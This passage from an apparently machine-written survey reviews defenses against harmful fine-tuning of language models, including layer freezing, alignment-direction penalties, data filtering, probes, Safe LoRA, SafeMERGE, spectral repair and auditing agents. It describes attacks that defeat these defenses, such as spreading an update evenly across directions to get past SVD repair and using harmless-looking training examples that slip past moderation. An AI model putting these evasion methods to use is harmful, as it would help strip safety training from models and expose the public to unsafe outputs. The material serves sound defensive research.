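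The position of the frozen layers mattered. Freezing layers 20 to 31 made almost no difference, while freezing about as many layers at the input end destroyed the defense. After the weakest attack, the model with layers 0 to 10 frozen scored worse than one with no defense (0.73 against 0.47). One explanation is that the early layers still held usable information about harmful text, which the attack could easily reconnect to the output. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that training only layers 0 to 3 is enough to remove most refusal. It also fits the results for Targeted Vaccine, where disturbing the last layers did not help either.

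It is hard to explain why, in the table, freezing only the last layer gave 0.67 after the largest attack, while freezing layers 20 to 31, which include the last layer, gave 0.13. Rosati and colleagues say that the method is sensitive to its settings, so small differences between rows are weak evidence. The difference between the early and late layers is too large and consistent to dismiss for that reason.

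Other evidence suggests that the defense has to change layers throughout the model. Rosati and colleagues decoded the hidden states at each layer to see how likely harmful text was there. Representation Noising made harmful text less likely at nearly every layer. Without its noise term, it did so mostly near the last layer.

Rosati and colleagues could still defeat the protection with higher learning rates and more data, and switching to a different collection of harmful questions could also break it. The failure on a new collection is particularly serious for an open-weight model, because its developer can't know which harmful examples an attacker will use. Later tests have been less favorable. In one, Liu and colleagues measured a 63% unsafe rate after training on 40% harmful data.

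### Penalizing movement away from the alignment direction

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, add a penalty to the loss that the provider minimizes during fine-tuning. They subtract the weights of the base model from those of the aligned model to get an alignment direction, $d = \theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$, which records how alignment training moved the weights. The method then splits the weight update into a part along $d$ and a part at right angles to it, and penalizes the second part:

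$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \lVert (I - C)\,\Delta W \rVert^2, \qquad C = \frac{d\,d^{\top}}{d^{\top} d}$$

Suppose a model has two weights, $d$ points along the first, and fine-tuning changes the weights by 3 and 4. The change of 3 incurs no penalty, and the change of 4 adds $16\lambda$ to the loss.

Yang and colleagues chose this penalty because safety was much less sensitive to movement along $d$. On three models, they could move the weights 13 to 67 times as far along $d$ as along the direction of a harmful update before safety failed.

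AsFT was tested by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on 1,000 examples, mostly from a news classification task. The penalty reduced the unsafe rate from 17.6% to 4.0% when 10% of the examples were harmful, and from 46.8% to 6.0% when 20% were. Task accuracy averaged 83.8% with the penalty and 83.3% without it. The unsafe rate stayed higher in some harder cases. With 10% harmful data, it fell from 73.6% to 15.2% on Llama-3-8B, and from 56.0% to 14.4% when Llama-2 was learning mathematics. AsFT was still safer on average than Safe LoRA, which projects the update only after training.

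The measured benefit is substantial, but the alignment direction may not be the reason for it. If $d$ is a single direction among billions, nearly every possible update is almost perpendicular to it. The penalty then restricts almost all movement, and such a general restriction might slow harmful learning wherever safety is located. Yang and colleagues tried penalizing movement along $d$ instead, and the unsafe rate stayed high. That penalty restricts only one direction, so it isn't a matched control. A better control would penalize movement perpendicular to a random direction.

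The method also requires the weights of the base model. The owner of a model has them, and many developers of open-weight models publish both versions. When the base weights are unavailable, Yang and colleagues offer a variant that estimates a harmful direction from harmful data. Across datasets of 500 to 2,500 examples, the variant's unsafe rate averaged 9.0%, compared with 3.2% for the main method and 14.8% for ordinary fine-tuning.

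### Weighting examples instead of layers

*Antibody* does not single out any layers or directions. It reduces the influence of training examples that look harmful. The provider first prepares the model by reducing the sharpness of its loss on harmful data:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sharp}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - \min_{\lVert \phi - \theta \rVert \le \rho} \mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\phi)$$

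This is the most that a small change in the weights could improve the model's fit to harmful answers. If this maximum is close to zero, harmful examples produce only small gradients when fine-tuning begins.

Small gradients can still add up, so the provider also weights the examples during fine-tuning. For example $i$ in a batch, with request $x_i$ and answer $y_i$, the weight depends on how likely the model finds that answer compared with a standard refusal $y_r$:

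$$r_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi(y_r \mid x_i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

A model with intact safety training should be more likely to refuse a harmful request than to comply, so a harmful example gets a low score. If a batch contained one harmless example with a score of 2 and one harmful example with a score of −2, the harmless one would receive 98% of the weight at $\tau = 1$.

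Each step of the method lowered the unsafe rate of Llama-2-7B when it was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 20% of them harmful and the rest mathematics problems. The rate was 23.9% with ordinary training, 13.0% with the flatter loss, and 4.4% with the example weights added. In the last step, the provider simulates a harmful update during preparation and trains the model to refuse even after it, which lowered the rate to 1.2%. Accuracy rose from 10.9% to 15.1%. The unsafe rate hardly changed as the harmful share varied between 5% and 25%.

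The method did less well on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, where 24.2% of answers were unsafe. The figure was 39.5% after ordinary training and 11.4% for Lisa, the defense that alternates between the customer's data and safety examples.

The weighting is weak against a malicious customer because the weights in each batch always sum to one. If every example in a batch is harmful, the harmful examples receive all the weight, and the flatter loss would have to provide most of the protection. The experiments did not test harmful shares above 25%.

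Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, tested this harder case on five models that can write code, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The attacker submitted only harmful examples, 300 in total. In their defense, SafeHold, the provider adds eight harmful requests of its own and two extra loss terms to every training step, without trying to identify which submitted examples are harmful. One loss term keeps the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer close to those of the original model, and the other trains it to produce a complete refusal.

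The second term is needed because a model can begin to refuse and then comply. In one fine-tuned model without the defense, Tian and colleagues found 68 requests for which the initial probability of refusing was between 60% and 90%. The model went on to produce harmful content for 52 of them.

SafeHold reduced the attack's average success rate from 95.1% to 23.1% on three sets of malicious coding requests. Five earlier defenses, including Vaccine, all left it above 47%. Models protected by SafeHold also solved more ordinary programming problems than models fine-tuned without a defense. SafeHold thus performs far better than freezing did on a purely harmful dataset, although nearly a quarter of the harmful requests still succeeded.

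### Whether safety has its own part of weight space

AsFT's explanation depends on safety having its own directions in weight space, and Targeted Vaccine's selection depends on some layers mattering more for safety than others. Ponkshe and colleagues, whose projection tests found the main alignment directions useful for mathematics and harmful behavior alike, also looked for a separate safety region elsewhere. They compared the main directions of several weight updates using

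$$\text{overlap}(A, B) = \frac{\lVert Q_A^{\top} Q_B \rVert_F^2}{\min(k_A, k_B)}$$

The columns of $Q_A$ are orthonormal and span the $k_A$ main directions of update $A$, and likewise for $B$. The overlap is 0 if the subspaces spanned by these directions are orthogonal and 1 if the smaller subspace lies inside the larger. For two single directions, it is the square of their cosine similarity.

If safety had its own region, the updates from alignment training and harmful fine-tuning should overlap strongly there, because one builds up what the other removes. Every pair of updates overlapped more than expected by chance, but the greatest overlap was between harmful fine-tuning and training on mathematics. The exception was in models that Ponkshe and colleagues had tuned specifically for safety, where the mathematics and safety updates overlapped most. When they repeated their projection tests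 on individual layers, no layer separated safety from ordinary learning.

Ponkshe and colleagues report similar results for hidden states, which did not consistently overlap more between two sets of harmful prompts than between harmful and mathematics prompts. Linear probes still succeeded in other studies. Lee and colleagues could separate harmful from harmless prompts quite well, and Tian and colleagues obtained AUROC values above 0.97 in late layers even after harmful fine-tuning. Both findings can hold because the overlap measure emphasizes the directions in which hidden states vary most, and a probe doesn't depend on those. Safety information can therefore be easy to read from a model without occupying a region large enough to isolate.

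These findings are consistent with AsFT's measured benefit, since a penalty on nearly all movement could work without a separate safety region. They also suggest that a stronger penalty would eventually interfere with the customer's task, and Yang and colleagues saw accuracy fall once $\lambda$ exceeded 10.

### How harmless updates can bend toward sensitive directions

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that training may damage safety even if a provider identifies the directions on which safety depends and confirms that a customer's task initially avoids them, because the direction of training changes along the way.

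They measure sensitivity with the Fisher information matrix $F$, which describes how strongly a small change in the weights alters the model's answers to a set of safety prompts. Close to the original weights, the damage from an update $\Delta\theta$ is approximately $\frac{1}{2}\Delta\theta^{\top} F \Delta\theta$. Let $P$ project an update onto the few most sensitive directions, and let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss. The argument needs three conditions at the original weights:

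- A few directions account for nearly all the sensitivity. Each has an eigenvalue of at least $\lambda$ in $F$ (here a measure of sensitivity, not AsFT's penalty), and the remaining eigenvalues sum to at most a small number $\varepsilon$.
- The first step of fine-tuning almost avoids those directions, so that $\lVert P g \rVert \le \varepsilon$.
- The fine-tuning loss curves toward them, so that $\lVert F^{1/2} P\, (\nabla g)\, g \rVert \ge \gamma$ for some $\gamma > 0$.

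If gradient descent takes very small steps, the weights after training time $t$ are

$$\theta(t) - \theta(0) = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2} (\nabla g)\, g + O(t^3)$$

The second condition makes the first term nearly harmless. The third condition ensures that the next term, which grows with the square of the training time, has a component in the sensitive directions.

An invented model with two weights, $x$ and $y$, makes this concrete. Both start at zero. Safety depends only on $y$, and the damage is $50y^2$. The fine-tuning loss is $-x - xy$, so gradient descent moves the weights at the rates

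$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 1 + y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x$$

At the start, $y$ isn't moving, so a provider that inspected the first gradient would see no threat to safety. But as soon as $x$ grows, $y$ begins to move. For small $t$, $x \approx t$ and $y \approx t^2/2$, so the damage is about $12.5\,t^4$. Doubling the training from $t = 0.1$ to $t = 0.2$ therefore increases the damage sixteenfold, from about 0.00125 to about 0.02.

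Springer and colleagues derive the same fourth-power growth for language models and suggest it explains why safety can seem to fail suddenly. In their general result, this growth appears only after the curvature term outgrows the small initial overlap $\varepsilon t$. Their proof also subtracts a remainder that may be as large as a multiple of $t^3$, which is bigger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small, so the fourth-power law follows only where this remainder is negligible. It is negligible in the example, where the damage is exactly quadratic in $y$.

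The theory is compatible with the results of Ponkshe and colleagues because it requires the sensitive directions to be few, but does not require them to serve only safety. If the customer's task also depends on those directions, the second condition fails, and the damage starts sooner and grows with $t^2$.

The argument is strongest against a check that a provider makes once, at the start of training. In the two-weight example, a provider that held $y$ at zero throughout training would prevent all the damage. Springer and colleagues respond that in a real model the sensitive directions rotate during training, so a fixed constraint gradually becomes outdated. AsFT could have this problem because it computes its alignment direction only once, although it applies its penalty at every step.

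The experiments support only part of the theory. Springer and colleagues estimated $F$ for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B from 100 safe answers, after compressing each weight matrix's gradients to 4,096 numbers. The eigenvalues of the estimated $F$ fell off sharply, as the first condition requires. But a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so some of this falloff was guaranteed. The team did not measure the curvature in the third condition because it would have required too much computation.

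Under full fine-tuning, the overlap between an update and the sensitive directions distinguished most of the dangerous datasets from the safe ones. Under LoRA, which commercial services typically use, there was no clear relationship between overlap and harm. Training on harmless data did not always damage safety. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, LoRA training on a hundred mathematics problems left Llama-3.2-3B almost unchanged (1.11 before, 1.10 after) but raised Qwen3-1.7B from 1.24 to 3.63.

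## Monitoring and repairing layers around a fine-tuning run

Hardening and constraining both change how a model trains. A provider can also leave the training procedure alone, screen the customer's data before the run, and inspect the trained model afterwards, then repair the model or reject the job. A layer has to meet fewer requirements for screening than for freezing. Its hidden states must be informative, but it doesn't matter whether an attacker could train around it.

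Some organizations can't screen anything because they download models that someone else has already fine-tuned. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes them as having to choose whether to deploy, block or patch a model without fully knowing how its supplier trained it.

### Screening the training data

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, try to find the harmless-looking training examples that weaken refusal. They first choose one layer of the customer's model with a scaling test like the one that Shen Li and colleagues used, strengthening and weakening each layer by a fraction $\alpha$ and counting refusals of 110 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests. With $c_\ell^{+}$ refusals after strengthening layer $\ell$ and $c_\ell^{-}$ after weakening it, the layer's sensitivity is

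$$k_\ell = \max_{\alpha \in \{0.1,\,0.2\}} \frac{c_\ell^{+}(\alpha) - c_\ell^{-}(\alpha)}{\alpha}$$

The most sensitive layer was layer 13 in Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and layer 18 in Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama-3-8B, layer 13 had a sensitivity of 370, which means a difference of 37 refusals at $\alpha = 0.1$ or 74 at $\alpha = 0.2$.

These choices don't match the published safety layers well. Hao Li and colleagues searched only from layer 11 upward because they assumed that earlier layers lack safety awareness, so they could not have found most of the band from layers 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B. In Phi-3-mini, they chose layer 21, well above the published band of layers 11 to 15.

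Next they pass 100 harmful requests through the model twice, once with compliant answers and once with refusals. They record the hidden state of the chosen layer at the end of each text and average the two groups separately. Each training example $d$, with hidden state $r_d$, then gets the score

$$\text{score}(d) = \cos(r_d, \bar r_{\text{unsafe}}) - \cos(r_d, \bar r_{\text{safe}})$$

A high score means that, in the chosen layer's representations, the example is more similar to compliance with a harmful request than to a refusal.

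To test the ranking, Hao Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 Alpaca examples, taken from the top of the ranking, from the bottom or at random. The table shows the unsafe rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

| Model | Before training | Random examples | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.5% | 15.0% | 35.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.5% | 18.5% | 39.0% | 0.0% |
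| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.0% | 11.0% | 31.0% | 0.5% |

The score clearly separates damaging examples from protective ones. In 16 of 18 comparisons across three models, two datasets and three sets of harmful requests, its top 1,000 examples did at least as much damage as those chosen by any of three competing methods. It also took less compute, ranking Alpaca in half an hour on one graphics processor, while the competitors needed three to six hours and in two cases several processors.

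Removing the worst examples from a customer's file helped much less. Hao Li and colleagues took 10,000 examples of programming, medical questions or mathematics, deleted the 2,000 with the highest scores and trained on the rest. Compared with deleting 2,000 at random, this reduced the share of answers to harmful requests that GPT-4o gave the worst rating by 4 to 6 percentage points for programming data, 0.5 to 5 for medical data and less than 1 for mathematics. Task performance stayed within one point. In three larger models, with 32 to 72 billion parameters, the share fell by 0.5, 0.75 and 6 points on medical data. The remaining 8,000 examples evidently caused most of the harm, and the researchers say that filtering alone can't fully prevent it.

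The score may also partly measure the style of an answer. Among the 1,000 highest-scoring Alpaca examples for Llama-3.1-8B, 872 had answers written point by point, compared with about 276 per 1,000 in the whole dataset. They were also two and a half times as long as average. Refusals tend to be short, so long lists may weaken refusal because they are so unlike it. But a provider that deletes them also deletes the most detailed answers in the file, and it would be useful to know how much protection it would get by deleting the longest answers instead.

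All these tests used harmless datasets, so they don't show how well the filter would stop a malicious customer. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) assembled eight attacks in which every training example looks harmless by itself, and basic content moderation of the data did not detect them. Any filter that scores examples one at a time could have the same weakness, so a provider also needs to examine the trained model.

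### Reading the hidden states after training

After fine-tuning, the provider has both the original and the fine-tuned weights and can compare how the two models process the same prompts. It can also fit a probe on the original model and use it on the fine-tuned one to flag harmful requests, even if the model no longer refuses them. When Lee and colleagues tested this on attacked models, the probe's ranking of prompts largely held up, but its original cutoff often failed.

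A probe gives a hidden state $h$ the score $w \cdot h + b$. If fine-tuning shifts every prompt's hidden state by about the same vector $\delta$, the new score is

$$w \cdot (h + \delta) + b = (w \cdot h + b) + w \cdot \delta$$

Every score moves by $w \cdot \delta$. Suppose three harmless prompts scored 1, 2 and 3, three harmful ones scored 6, 7 and 8, and the cutoff was 4.5. If an attack lowers all six scores by 4, the harmful prompts still score highest, at 2, 3 and 4, but they fall below the cutoff, so the monitor flags none of them.

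Real shifts are less uniform, but the measurements fit this explanation. The further the average score had moved, the less accurate the old cutoff was (rank correlation −0.80). The ranking probably survives because it comes mostly from pretraining, as the similar results for base models suggest, and because a hundred examples of compliance are unlikely to erase a model's ability to tell which requests are harmful.

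The remedy is to choose a new cutoff. A provider may not have a fresh set of harmful prompts for every job, so Lee and colleagues used only harmless ones. They ran 100 of them through the attacked model and set the cutoff at the 95th percentile of the scores, aiming for 5% false alarms. Accuracy was as low as 45% in one layer of the attacked Qwen2.5-14B but reached 96 to 97% in an early layer of OLMo-2-7B.

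Those figures come from prompts that Lee and colleagues also used to fit the probe. In a stricter test on Llama-3.1-8B, they used separate prompts for fitting, setting the cutoff and testing. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts, so guessing gives 50%. The new cutoff raised balanced accuracy from 60.2% to 71.3%. The false alarm rate on new harmless prompts ranged from 4% to 9%. Recalibrating after a harmless fine-tuning job lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 6.3 points.

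At 71%, the monitor would still make too many mistakes to replace refusal. It also leaves the model itself unrepaired.

### Projecting the update

Many repair methods work on the weight update instead of the hidden states. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, start with the difference between a model's aligned and base weights, as AsFT does, but they apply it after training. For each weight matrix $i$ with an adapter, they compute

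$$V^i = W^i_{\text{aligned}} - W^i_{\text{unaligned}}, \qquad C^i = \frac{V^i V^{i\top}}{\lVert V^i \rVert_F}$$

Multiplying an update by $C^i$ emphasizes the directions that alignment training changed most and suppresses the others. This is a fast approximation of an exact projection, $V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$, but unlike a projection, it also rescales the components it keeps. The approximation took about 9 milliseconds to compute, compared with 2.2 seconds for the exact projection, and gave a safer and more useful model after training on harmful data.

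Changing every matrix could erase the customer's task, so Hsu and colleagues change only those whose updates point away from the alignment directions. They replace $\Delta W^i$ with $C^i \Delta W^i$ when

$$\frac{\langle \Delta W^i,\, C^i \Delta W^i \rangle_F}{\lVert \Delta W^i \rVert_F\, \lVert C^i \Delta W^i \rVert_F} < \tau$$

The left side is the cosine similarity between the update before and after projection. Suppose the update is (3, 4) and the projection keeps only the first number, giving (3, 0). The cosine similarity is 0.6, so a threshold of 0.35 would leave the update alone and a threshold of 0.7 would replace it.

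The first test used a hundred harmful examples to fine-tune Llama-2-7B-Chat. GPT-4 rated the model's answers from 1 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), and the average rose from 1.06 to 4.66. Safe LoRA brought it back to 1.06 by projecting every matrix. But a provider that knew the data was entirely harmful could get the same result by discarding the update.

The harder case is a fine-tuning job that also teaches the model something useful. Hsu and colleagues mixed 100 harmful examples with 1,000 examples of dialogue summarization. They scored the summaries by word overlap with reference summaries, and counted an attack as successful if the answer to a harmful request contained no refusal phrase.

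| Model | Repair | Harmfulness, 1 to 5 | Attacker's success | Summary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | None | 2.63 | 45.5% | 50.7% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Safe LoRA | 1.30 | 8.8% | 49.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 1.65 | 20.6% | 49.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Safe LoRA | 1.27 | 10.3% | 49.0% |

With a threshold of 0.35, Safe LoRA changed only seven of Llama-2's 64 adapted matrices, about 11%. Llama-3 needed changes to about 35% of its adapted matrices. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2 had a summary score of 34% and Llama-3 had 29%. The repair kept nearly all of the improvement that fine-tuning made to these scores.

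A later test was much less favorable to Safe LoRA. In *NLSR*, Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama-3-8B model on sentiment classification with 1 to 30% harmful examples. On average, 61.1% of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe without repair, 53.1% with Safe LoRA, and 22.8% with the paper's own method. That method builds an extra-safe version of the model, finds the neurons that matter most for safety, and copies them from that version into the layers where fine-tuning changed such neurons most. Task accuracy was about 95% in all three cases.

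Yi and colleagues had done the model's safety training themselves, with 2,000 preference examples, and used much larger adapters than Hsu and colleagues, so the two results may differ for reasons unrelated to the repair. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general problem across more than thirty methods. Researchers typically test a repair on their own damaged model with their own judge. *SafeTune* also points out that the more narrowly a repair targets part of a model, the more it depends on having located safety correctly.

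### Merging in safer layers

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, use the same cosine test to choose matrices, but they blend the chosen updates with updates from a second adapter. They train this second adapter to refuse harmful requests. If $\Delta W_f^i$ is the customer's update and $\Delta W_s^i$ the safe one, the merged update is

$$\Delta W^i_{\text{merge}} = \alpha\, \Delta W_f^i + (1-\alpha)\, \Delta W_s^i$$

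Setting the weight $\alpha$ between 0.7 and 0.8 worked well, so the chosen matrices keep most of the customer's update. The provider needs to train the safe adapter only once, on at most 2,500 public examples, and can reuse it for every job on that model.

Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned four models on school mathematics and on medical questions. The table gives the unsafe rate after the mathematics training. The last column shows the rate for a simpler defense that mixes 2,500 safety examples into the customer's data.

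| Model | Before training | No repair | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE | Safety examples in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 5.0% | 27.8% | 10.2% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3% | 28.3% | 15.1% | 8.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 25.3% | 22.3% | 8.2% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.2% | 22.1% | 19.4% | 10.1% | 12.5% |

With SafeMERGE, math accuracy ranged from 0.4 points below ordinary fine-tuning to 2.8 points above it. Three of the four models ended up safer than they were before the customer's fine-tuning job. Restoring lost refusal behavior can't explain that, so the safe adapter must have added new safety training.

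The repair is also less selective than its description suggests. Roughly half of the adapted matrices counted as deviating and were merged (28 or 29 of 64 in the Llama models and 34 of 56 in the Qwen models). The choice of test still mattered. When Djuhera and colleagues chose matrices by Euclidean distance instead of the cosine test, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in mathematics fell from 78.5% to 42.1% and its unsafe rate doubled.

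For a provider that runs the training, mixing in safety examples gives much of the same benefit without a second adapter. Merging is more attractive when training is already finished. The evidence for both covers only harmless customer data, because Djuhera and colleagues did not test deliberate attacks.

### Removing the largest directions

Safe LoRA needs the base model, and SafeMERGE needs the base model and a safe adapter. Lee and colleagues tried a repair that needs only the update. Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces, found by singular value decomposition:

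$$\Delta W = \sum_j s_j\, u_j v_j^{\top}$$

Each piece responds to one direction $v_j$ in its input and writes along one direction $u_j$ in its output, with a strength $s_j$ called the singular value. A small example has two pieces, with singular values 4 and 2:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

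Removing the top direction leaves only the last matrix and deletes 80% of the update's squared size, since the squared singular values are 16 and 4. The repair is based on the assumption that a short harmful run mostly teaches a model one simple behavior, to comply, and that this behavior is encoded in the few strongest directions.

Lee and colleagues removed the top two directions from every adapted matrix of four attacked models: Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu-3-8B-DPO, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. Refusal rates returned to between 76 and 100% in every run where the attack had worked. Removing two random directions never raised refusal above 26%, but this control isn't fully matched because random directions also carry less of the update. The repair did not make the models overcautious in the subset of runs where this was tested. They refused 0.8% of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts, compared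 with 3.5% for the original models.

These attacks all trained adapters on the attention matrices only, for three passes over the data. Under those conditions, the repair restored refusal on Llama-3.1-8B to 99% of its original rate. This fell to 74% when the adapters also covered the feed-forward matrices, and to 35% with eight passes instead of three. A customer might ask for both changes to make a model learn more thoroughly, and neither was an attempt to defeat the repair.

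An attacker who anticipated the repair defeated it. The attack spread the update more evenly over the available directions, so that the top two held 15% of the update's squared size instead of about 60%. After the repair, the model refused nothing and Llama-Guard rated 94 to 98% of its answers unsafe. This attacker could change the training objective, which someone who trains an adapter elsewhere and publishes it can also do, but a customer who only uploads data to a fine-tuning service can't.

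Removing directions may also undo much of what an honest customer gained from fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues repaired nine Llama-3.1-8B models trained on mixtures with 5 to 35% harmful examples, removing the fewest directions that restored refusal. The repaired models kept 98% of their improvement as measured by the probability they assigned to reference answers, but only 28% as measured by ROUGE-L on answers they generated. Removing four directions restored refusal in all nine models, but one or two were often enough, and the singular values did not predict how many a given model would need.

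### Projection compared with plain shrinking

A projection like Safe LoRA's might do better because it uses information about alignment training, not just the size of each direction. But projecting an update usually also shrinks it, and a smaller update does less damage regardless of its direction. Lee and colleagues therefore compared projecting every matrix with a control that shrank each matrix's update by the same amount without changing its direction. They measured how often Llama-3.1-8B then refused harmful requests.

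| Attack | No repair | Projection | Shrinking alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, attention only, three passes | 0% | 80–94% | 28–70% |
| Ordinary, all matrices, five passes | 0% | 88–96% | 48–78% |
| Adaptive, evenly spread update | 0% | 94–98% | 94–98% |
| Second adaptive attack | 2–6% | 92–94% | 92–94% |

The projection worked better than shrinking the updates against ordinary attacks. Refusal returned under both adaptive attacks, but there the projection did no better than shrinking, so the alignment directions had no measurable benefit. The adaptive attacks produced smaller updates to begin with, which may be why shrinking was enough.

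Both repairs left only 8 to 17% of the update's size, so they came close to undoing the training, and the model might no longer perform a customer's task well. A more selective projection kept more of the update but restored much less refusal. With a threshold of 0.5, it restored at most 4% of refusal after the ordinary attacks. The result weakens any claim that a repair works because it has found where safety is located, since a provider could sometimes get the same effect by scaling down the whole update.

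### Deciding which jobs to reject

If a repair sometimes fails, a provider needs to know when. Lee and colleagues tested whether the shape of an update could warn that removing two directions would not be enough. Their detector measures how evenly an update is spread, using the participation ratio:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j s_j^2\right)^2}{\sum_j s_j^4}$$

For the small matrix above, with singular values 4 and 2, the ratio is $20^2/272 \approx 1.47$. It would be 2 if the two singular values were equal and 1 if only one were nonzero. Lee and colleagues averaged the ratio over the attention matrices and divided by the adapter's rank, so that a perfectly even update scores 1.

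They chose the cutoff from 75 harmless fine-tuning runs on Llama-3.1-8B, allowing 5% false alarms, and applied it to 14 attacks on which the repair had failed, meaning that refusal stayed below 80% of its original rate. The detector flagged three, all of them evenly spread attacks. These scored about 0.97, while no harmless run scored above 0.554. The attacker could not evade the detector by spreading the update less, because the score never fell below 0.80 across a 300-fold range of settings.

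The detector missed ten ordinary attacks and one adaptive attack. Their scores, from 0.30 to 0.37, were well inside the range for harmless runs. The participation ratio measures how an update is distributed, and a customer's legitimate task can produce the same distribution as a harmful one.

A low detection rate is especially problematic when few customers are malicious. Suppose a provider handles 10,000 jobs, 100 of them bad, meaning the repair would fail on them. If the detector's rates carried over, it would catch 3/14 of the bad jobs, or about 21, and wrongly flag 5% of the 9,900 good ones, or 495. Only about one flagged job in 25 would be bad, and about 79 bad jobs would go unflagged. The estimate of 21 also depends on how common the unusual attack is, since the detector might catch none if all 100 bad jobs were ordinary attacks like the ten it missed.

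Egler and colleagues' auditing agent does better because it examines the model's behavior. The agent is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, that can read the training data, query the original and fine-tuned models, and run safety tests adapted to what it finds. It then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10. On the eight attacks and five harmless jobs, it detected 56.2% of the attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate and 60.1% at 5%. With only the training data, it detected 23.1% at the 1% rate. The table applies these rates to the same 10,000 jobs, but the "bad" jobs are now attacks like those used to test the agent.

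| Check | Bad jobs caught, of 100 | False alarms | Share of flagged jobs that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral detector, 5% false alarms | 21 | 495 | 4% |
| Auditing agent, 1% false alarms | 56 | 99 | 36% |
| Auditing agent, 5% false alarms | 60 | 495 | 11% |

Accepting a false-alarm rate of 5% instead of 1% would catch four more bad jobs and wrongly flag 396 more customers. The false-alarm rate is a rough estimate from 20 audits of each of five harmless jobs, so a single mistaken audit moves it by one percentage point. Some of those mistakes may be justified, since Egler and colleagues attribute some of the agent's errors to real weaknesses it noticed in models trained on harmless data.

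## Protecting layers once the weights are public

Freezing, penalties, screening and repair all depend on a provider that controls the training run or can inspect its result. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can skip these measures. A developer who wants to protect a published model has two options left: changing the weights before release so that harmful training works badly on them, or keeping a small part of the model out of the user's reach, as in a partially protected release.

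### A layer meant to stop harmful gradients

Huang and colleagues, who define the partially protected release, insert two fixed components after the last transformer layer. The first is a "cubic layer", which turns a hidden state $h$ into

$$O(h) = \left((hW)\,h^{\top}\right) h$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state of one token, written as a row vector, and $W$ is a square matrix that is never trained. The part in large brackets is a single number, $s$, so the layer only scales the hidden state, giving $O(h) = s\,h$.

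The developer builds $W$ from the hidden states that a set of harmful examples produces. They first find directions of length 1 that are at right angles to each other and to all of those states. They then set $W = VV^{\top}$, where the columns of $V$ are these directions, so $hW = 0$ for every hidden state $h$ from these examples.

To see the effect on training, let $G$ be the gradient that arrives at the cubic layer from the output side. Because $W$ is symmetric, a small change $dh$ changes $s$ by $2(hW)\,dh^{\top}$, and the gradient that continues to the layers below is

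$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = 2\,(G h^{\top})(hW) + s\,G, \qquad s = (hW)\,h^{\top}$$

Both terms contain $hW$. If $hW = 0$, the gradient vanishes, and the transformer layers learn nothing from that token.

A case with two dimensions shows this in numbers. Suppose all harmful states lie along the first axis. The only direction at right angles to them is the second axis, so

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad s = h_2^2$$

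For the harmful state $(3, 0)$, $s = 0$ and the gradient is zero whatever $G$ is. For a harmless state $(1, 2)$, $s = 4$. If $G = (1, 1)$, the gradient is $2 \cdot 3 \cdot (0, 2) + 4 \cdot (1, 1) = (4, 16)$, so training continues.

The cubic layer also distorts the model's normal operation, since it turns $(1, 2)$ into $(4, 8)$. The second component, the inverse adapter, corrects this. It takes the cubic layer's output $y$ and computes

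$$h = y\,(y W y^{\top})^{-1/3}$$

For $y = (4, 8)$, $yWy^{\top}$ is 64, its cube root is 4, and dividing by 4 gives back $(1, 2)$.

### Where the blocking comes from

The gradient has to travel back through the inverse adapter as well as the cubic layer. Whenever $s > 0$, the adapter undoes the cubic layer exactly, so the pair computes $h_{\text{out}} = h$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial h_{\text{out}}}{\partial h} = \frac{\partial h_{\text{out}}}{\partial O}\,\frac{\partial O}{\partial h} = I$$

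and the gradient passes through the pair unchanged. Take the state $(3, 0.1)$, which is very close to the harmful axis. Here $s = 0.01$. The cubic layer shrinks the gradient for the first number to a hundredth, and the adapter then makes up for this with a factor of 100.

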